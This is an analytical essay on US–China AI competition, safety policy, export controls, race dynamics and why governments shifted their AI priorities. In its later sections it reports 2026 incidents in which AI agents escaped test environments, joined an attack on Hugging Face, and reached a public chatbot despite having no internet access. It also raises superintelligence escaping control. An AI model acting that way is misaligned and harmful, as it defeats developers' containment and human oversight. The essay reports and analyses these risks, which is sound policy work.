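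Two recent sources describe the American lead over China in AI as small and shrinking. The Cipher Brief puts it at two to three months, down from an assumed year or more, despite strict export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure is harder to interpret, because a gap in test scores can narrow simply because both sides are nearing the maximum score.

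Leads shrink partly because knowledge about AI is hard to contain. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, who copy and reverse-engineer whatever the leader builds. The American Action Plan also spreads this knowledge by encouraging developers to publish open-weight models.

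The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for relying on a lead in AI to provide time for safety work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against postponing AI safety work until powerful AI is close. Ord expects that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time to work on control.

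A lead in chips may last longer than a lead in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years. The United States could therefore run frontier research below full speed without losing its lead, for instance by capping the computing power that laboratories devote to it, while people continued to use AI widely. If both countries used the same share of their computing power for research and the United States then halved its share, it would still have more than four times as much research computing power as China.

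Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and examines only whether the United States has room to do it. The US lead in chips also depends on policy. Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which two CNAS researchers think threatens a key American advantage. However, the Commerce Department tightened other restrictions in November 2026.

The first premise is therefore doubtful if officials mean a lead in models, but fairly plausible if they mean a lead in computing power. In the second case, Washington has room to be more cautious than it has been.

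### Would a government spend its lead on safety?

Trump's own statements are hard to reconcile with this premise. "We are leading China by a lot," he says in a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*. Yet he called off his May 2026 order, which would have given the government 90 days of early access to models, because he did not want to hinder that lead. If the lead is large, the country could have given up 90 days of it. Even if it is only two or three months, the order would not have used up all of it, because a developer can work on its next model while officials test the last one.

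A lead in AI can give a government time to work on safety, but slowing down to do that work shrinks the lead. Officials who believe it would be a disaster for China to catch up will always find a reason to put off slowing down. The Action Plan's goal of unchallenged dominance sets no point at which the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down. Biden was more willing to impose duties on developers, but reporting and voluntary tests took them little time, so he didn't give up much of the lead either.

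A government also has to recognise when to use its lead. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's capabilities. Even the month of early access that Trump's June order allows could come too late.

The benefits of safety spending might also be lost if developers who trust their safeguards move faster. In July 2023 Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, compared the ability to slow down to having brakes on a car and said it could help the United States accelerate safely and win (Fortune, 2023). Although this is a good argument for being able to slow down, Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

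Some researchers doubt that safety measures reduce a country's lead by much. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries that cope better with AI accidents could build up decisive competitive advantages over time. Abiri similarly argues that regulation can give companies clear rules and attract investment. Much of the research Abiri cites is about environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. These rules are an imperfect comparison because a factory can keep producing while it installs a filter, but a developer may have to wait for the result of a serious safety test. To the extent that Jackson and Abiri are right, a government does not need to be ahead in AI to be careful.

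### What happens if rivals speed up?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that trying to win could provoke the race that American officials think they are already in. They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, or that either country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But China may feel it has to compete if Americans keep insisting that whoever wins AI wins everything.

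China's record partly supports them. Its plans emphasise applications, and the Qiushi essay of November 2026 treats an intelligence explosion as a danger, not a prize. But China set out in 2017 to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation, long before the Action Plan, so Washington did not create that ambition. American policy has more plausibly affected the direction of China's efforts, since export controls gave China a strong reason to develop its own chips. The third premise therefore looks weak for chips and uncertain for superintelligence.

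Rendall and colleagues expect a race to bring three dangers, one of which is that the United States could lose it. In the model that Hatz describes, competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. A lead that kept growing might then make everyone safer, while an attempt to lead that left two countries nearly tied would produce the worst case. A lead of two or three months seems closer to the second outcome.

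Another danger is war. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways it could start:

- Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.
- Officials can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might expect to win the same war.
- A government might fear that its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Even if the fear was unfounded, it could make leaders quick to strike.
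- A country that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before it was too late.

The last of these is the most disputed. Rendall and colleagues themselves acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless research project. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not taking a similar risk while the United States builds superintelligence, and then accepting American terms.

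*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether a race would be destabilising. Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. Kreps's view has some merit, because AGI could give countries better information and so prevent a war that starts from a mistake. But countries would not have that benefit until they had AGI, and until then they would fear a rival getting it first.

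The third danger is losing control of AI. A race would leave less time to solve alignment and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. It would also make both countries more secretive, so outsiders could not debate the risks and researchers in one country would struggle to learn from accidents in the other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* contends that the rivalry has already held back an international framework for safe AI. Who is ahead matters least for this danger, because a superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

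### Can deregulation weaken national security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether removing safety rules serves it. He describes supporters of deregulation as believing that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it did not become law. The moratorium's supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it.

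Abiri argues that this reasoning fails in every period he considers. In the near term, weaker rules expose a country to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, once models can guide small groups through designing and spreading a pathogen, a country that doesn't screen DNA orders or test dangerous models makes itself easier to attack. In the long term, companies would race to deploy AGI without the rules that might keep it under human control. When several countries reason this way, each becomes less safe, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

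The argument is strongest for biological weapons, because a terrorist could use an American model to attack Americans, and a lead over China would not help the victims. It describes Washington's overall policy less fairly, because the administration has not given up every safeguard for speed. The Action Plan proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders, and the June 2026 order strengthened cyber defences. Abiri also treats losing control of AGI as a certain result of deregulation, but the evidence supports only a higher risk. Still, the official case for winning omits even that higher risk and presents safety rules mainly as a burden.

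### Why not slow down alone?

Defenders of seeking a lead in AI reply that restraint by one country may only change who causes the catastrophe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the American research organisation RAND, examines this fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The United States and China could each push for AGI because slowing down might give the other a decisive advantage. RAND notes that they could also decide that the risks of hurrying outweigh the benefit of being first, which would make restraint easier.

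In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the belief that China would not slow down if the United States did. He calls it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. His claim is too confident, since nobody has tested it. China might use an American pause to catch up, and its leaders have not publicly promised otherwise.

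However, the reply bears on shared risk only if the rival would be less careful. If China were just as careful as the United States, an American slowdown might reduce Washington's influence without making loss of control more likely. US texts mostly assume that the rival would be less careful and seldom defend the assumption. The two governments' publications do not settle whether it is true. Both governments rely on voluntary measures against loss of control, and neither has announced a limit at which a developer must stop. China's guidance describes the danger in more detail, while the White House accord calls for outside audits. The reply is much stronger for deliberate attacks, because a hostile government with better AI could use it against the United States even if it kept the AI under careful control.

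A joint slowdown would avoid the problem if each side could check on the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. If they are right about algorithms, an agreement would probably be easier to verify soon, while frontier training still needs huge numbers of chips, than in ten years.

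Any deal would also have to offer China something. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American think tank AEI, insists that if the United States slows down, it needs China to show restraint in return. But Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual one. History supports the first of Salib's claims. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because, according to a RAND study that Hatz summarises, it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

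A lead could reduce the shared risk if the United States offered to give up part of it in return for limits that both it and China could check. Officials would have to treat the lead as a means rather than an end, but in the autumn of 2026 Trump rejected even working with China on AI safety.

### How much capability does defence need?

The other reply is that countries need advanced AI to protect themselves, whatever agreements they make. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument when he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where the kind of head start that the June order gives defenders is useful even if it lasts only three months. The United States leads by roughly that much, which is far too little time to solve alignment.

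The strength of the case for leading in AI depends partly on which danger is more pressing. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. An official who worries mostly about hackers next year has good reason to want a capable model early, but one who worries about superintelligence should hesitate, because building better defensive models also brings more dangerous ones closer.

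However, a country does not need to dominate AI to defend itself. Daniel Remler of CNAS argues that Chinese frontier systems threaten American security however large the American lead is, and he wants officials to stop thinking in terms of a race. A better American model helps a hospital that is vulnerable to a Chinese one only if someone uses it to repair the hospital's software.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases its strategy on a similar idea. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep its leaders' long-term options open, instead of trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. These measures would be useful whoever reached AGI first, so the case for them doesn't depend on any of the three premises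 about the lead. But resilience against a Chinese attack would not stop an American model from escaping its developer, although well-defended networks would limit the damage.

Restraint makes more sense if a country can survive coming second. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, describes how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. If AGI can weaken a country's position as well as strengthen it, building it first does not guarantee dominance. Officials who accepted this would fear a rival's success less, and so have less reason to risk catastrophe to prevent it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

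A lead in safety research would reduce the shared risk with few of these complications. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learned how to align one would have a selfish reason to share the method. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A study in Hatz's review found that sharing is harder when the technology is more complex, because each side then has to reveal sensitive information and trust the other with it. A method for keeping a frontier model under control could well reveal how the model works, and might help a rival build a more capable one.

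## Why did the emphasis shift?

The change of president best explains Washington's turn away from safety duties in January 2025, but it doesn't explain why Britain and the European Union put growth first at about the same time. Officials there were already worried about weak economies and reliance on foreign technology. In 2026, a model with unusual hacking skill, followed by a series of escaped AI agents, led many governments to write about danger again in official texts. Lobbying by AI companies probably affected some policies, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

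Governments seldom say why they changed their minds, but dates can rule out explanations that rely on events after the shift. Comparing governments also helps, because an event that everyone noticed should have affected all of them, while a new president should mainly have changed that country's strategy.

| Explanation | Which governments should have moved | When |
|---|---|---|
| A change of government | Those with new leaders, in the direction the leaders had promised | Soon after they took office |
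| The shock of DeepSeek's model | All, and the United States most | After 20 January 2025 |
| Lobbying by companies | Those that AI companies can most easily reach, in the direction the companies wanted | After the companies asked |
| Slow growth and fear of dependence | Britain and the EU | Gradually, whatever happened in Washington |
| Doubt that catastrophe is likely | Any whose officials had become less afraid | Gradually, with a reversal if new evidence alarmed them |
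| More capable models and security incidents | All | From April 2026 |

### A new president and a Chinese model

The shift in US policy coincided almost exactly with a change of president. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later he made "dominance" the aim of US policy.

The wish to beat China predated the new president. Axios reporters, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wrote that Biden's senior officials worked privately "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Nobody else can check the conversations they were paraphrasing, but Biden's chip controls and his 2024 memorandum also suggest this aim. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds "AI nationalism" in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. This is the belief that American companies promote the country's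 values and interests by building AI. Both parties wanted the lead, and the new president mostly changed how much safety the government would give up for it.

Trump's own reasons may have been partly commercial. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, recalls that Trump barely mentioned AI during the campaign. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest grew when he saw that AI companies could spend orders of magnitude more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big car company might promise to invest. The day after his inauguration, Trump announced a $500 billion infrastructure project alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. One unnamed official is weak evidence, but this explanation is consistent with the announcement and doesn't assume Trump had any view about catastrophe.

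The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. A week later, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value as investors worried about how cheap R1 was. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" but also welcomed cheaper AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Meyer (2025) wrote that the administration appeared to have been as blindsided as the investors. If so, DeepSeek can't have been the reason for orders that Trump had already signed. His adviser David Sacks later used R1 to justify the revocation in hindsight, saying it showed that Trump had been right.

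On 30 January the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the White House to consider tighter controls on the chips DeepSeek needed (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025). Some people used the DeepSeek shock to argue for looser rules at home and others used it to argue for stricter rules on exports, presumably depending on what they already wanted.

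DeepSeek may still have influenced the Action Plan of July 2025. R1 was an open-weight model, and the plan sought to make American open-weight models global standards. If so, DeepSeek influenced that one policy but not the plan's overall goal, which Trump had set before the market fell.

### What evidence of lobbying can show

Before writing the Action Plan, the administration asked for comments, and the largest AI companies presented their requests as ways to compete with China. In submissions quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and Anthropic referred to China's efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems".

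Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The article is based largely on a 2026 study that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. It also traces the argument about competition with China through earlier campaigns. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

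The companies also had access to the new administration. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, an AI company with military contracts.

This is good evidence of what companies wanted, how they argued for it and whom they knew. It is much weaker evidence that officials would have chosen differently without them, because companies often lobby people who already agree. The submissions also came after Trump had made dominance the goal, so the companies may have been repeating the government's language to get what they wanted. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but that would only work on officials who were already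 afraid of China.

Researchers disagree about where the fear came from. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of China racing to superintelligence. In a study of the related idea of an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute that idea largely to state actors and policy commentators, while noting critics who say it serves technology firms and defence contractors. The two findings are compatible, since "US-associated actors" can include government officials. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to a plan that China's State Council published in 2017.

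Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research organisations that, in its account, seem to have shaped Biden's thinking on China.

Influence is easier to judge from cases where companies disagreed with each other or with the government. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", while Anthropic wanted stricter ones, and neither fully got its way. Trump let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, but his officials said that exports to Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries needed a licence, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a federal body to evaluate the most capable models, without the power to block them. The White House accord that September included no such requirement, so the government did less than a leading developer had asked for. In Brussels, European executives wanted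 a pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties on frontier models, but got only the pause in the high-risk rules.

Lobbying therefore explains parts of the Action Plan fairly well, such as its help for data centres and pressure on state laws. It explains the goal of dominance less well, because Trump could have adopted that goal without the companies' influence. It also explains little about China, where the Party has far more power over developers than American companies have over Beijing.

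### Growth and dependence in Europe and Britain

Neither Trump's election nor DeepSeek's R1 can have started the turn to growth in Europe. Mario Draghi published his report on Europe's competitiveness in September 2024, two months before Trump won. Britain's Labour government asked Matt Clifford for a growth plan that summer and published it a week before Trump took office and R1 came out.

Changes of government don't explain the shift either. Labour had promised binding rules on frontier developers, so its victory should have moved Britain towards regulation. The European Commission has had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, since 2019.

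Economic worry may also explain why the EU postponed only the rules that would have burdened many of its own companies. Fear of dependence was still strong in June 2026, when the EU announced a plan to make governments store critical data on EU-owned cloud services, as Transformer reported.

Washington may have pushed Europe further in the same direction. Britain dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name three days after Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Ministers may have wanted to please the new administration, but the timing is also consistent with a change they had planned earlier as part of their growth policy.

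However, fear of dependence doesn't predict whether a government will regulate. It makes British ministers hesitate. The EU depends on the same American companies, but it has a much bigger market to bargain with and had adopted its AI Act before the emphasis shifted.

### Did officials stop fearing a catastrophe?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Trump's advisers were more divided. Transformer reports that one of them, Sriram Krishnan, said the belief that AGI was near was harmful and had been "effectively proven wrong".

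An official who agrees with Krishnan has little reason to demand safety reports from developers. They also have less reason to keep advanced chips from China, and may prefer to sell American technology as widely as possible. This was roughly the administration's policy in 2025, so doubt is a plausible explanation for it. But Nvidia's commercial interests would lead to the same policy on chips, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

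Doubt about catastrophic risk does less to explain the shift in other governments, which did not generally become less worried in 2025. Britain kept funding research on loss of control over AI, and the EU kept its duties on frontier models. Chinese official guidance put more weight on loss of control in September 2025 than it had a year earlier.

Western officials may still have worried about catastrophic risk, but less than before. More than a year had passed since the Bletchley summit without a catastrophe, which could help explain the mild statement in Paris. However, ministers who want growth have a reason to sound unconcerned, so their public remarks are a poor guide to what they believe.

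### Mythos, the escapes and the employees' statement

The main events of 2026, with the two American texts they may have caused, came in this order:

- April: Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its ability to hack.
- 2 June: Trump signed the order on early access to frontier models.
- 20 July: OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. Thousands had escaped their test environment and hundreds had joined the attack, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.
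- 28 July: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to pace AI development.
- By 31 July: Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, which it attributed to failures in its testing environment, as Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reported.
- 9 September: Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which it had missed in an earlier review (KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*).
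- 20 September: an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The company disclosed this five days later and paused training for the second time.
- 29 September: Trump and six companies signed the White House accord.

The June order looks like a response to Mythos, and can't have been one to the summer's escapes. It deals almost entirely with hacking, and commentators linked it to Mythos at the time, including Lohrmann (2026) in *The Mythos Race*. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear gain in finding them. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, pointed out that people inside Anthropic had Mythos about a month before the government knew of it. That would give officials a good reason to want earlier access.

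They may also have wanted access for competitive reasons. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in offensive cyber operations by June.

Mythos also seems to have shifted the balance among Trump's advisers. David Sacks had tried to stop the order. After Trump called off the first signing, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration did not abandon its main aim, although *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented the order as a drastic change. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the order on a page that opens with "a race to achieve global dominance".

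The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), makes a different argument for precaution. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace" such research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

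Some coverage overstated the employees' request, which was for the means to slow down if it became necessary. ABC7's headline, for example, was *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The number of signatories grew from 1,134 in Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, to about 1,337 by the time of *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by Clark, one of the signatories.

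The escapes may have encouraged people to sign, but they probably didn't inspire the argument. The statement doesn't mention them, and in early June Anthropic had already called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

Its effect on policy is hard to see. The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry, but they did not get what they asked for. The White House accord contains no tools for pacing development and no international effort. The signatories may have helped bring about the meeting where the companies signed the accord, since that meeting followed suggestions from technology leaders to slow down.

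### A common cause with different results

The incidents are the explanation that best fits the comparison between governments. After July, American companies promised that their models would not hack systems in unintended ways. British ministers considered adding loss of control to a cybersecurity bill, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and China's standards committee cited reports of models breaking out of test environments. These governments had different leaders, economies and relations with AI companies, so a shared cause is more plausible than a separate one for each.

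The incidents probably affected what officials asked and wrote more than when they did so. The EU had fixed the start of enforcement two years earlier, and China's committee revises its framework every September. Britain also had a new prime minister by the time it acted, which may have contributed to the shift.

The incidents don't explain how far each government went. At the accord's launch, Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). British ministers still feared losing access to American models. The Commission could demand answers because it already had a law. The older motives of growth, rivalry and dependence seem to have limited what governments did about the new fear.

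Public opinion explains the accord about as well as official alarm does. Smith described how opposition to data centres had united parts of the left and right by late 2025. In a survey that Transformer cites, only 26% of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, and the escapes could have alarmed both voters and officials.

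China's stronger warnings, in the September 2026 safety framework and the later Qiushi essay, also have more than one plausible cause. Officials may have been responding to the escapes, building on a concern that Chinese experts had held since at least 2024, or trying to appear responsible before Xi met Trump. A change of leader is the only explanation that the record clearly rules out, because Xi has led China throughout.
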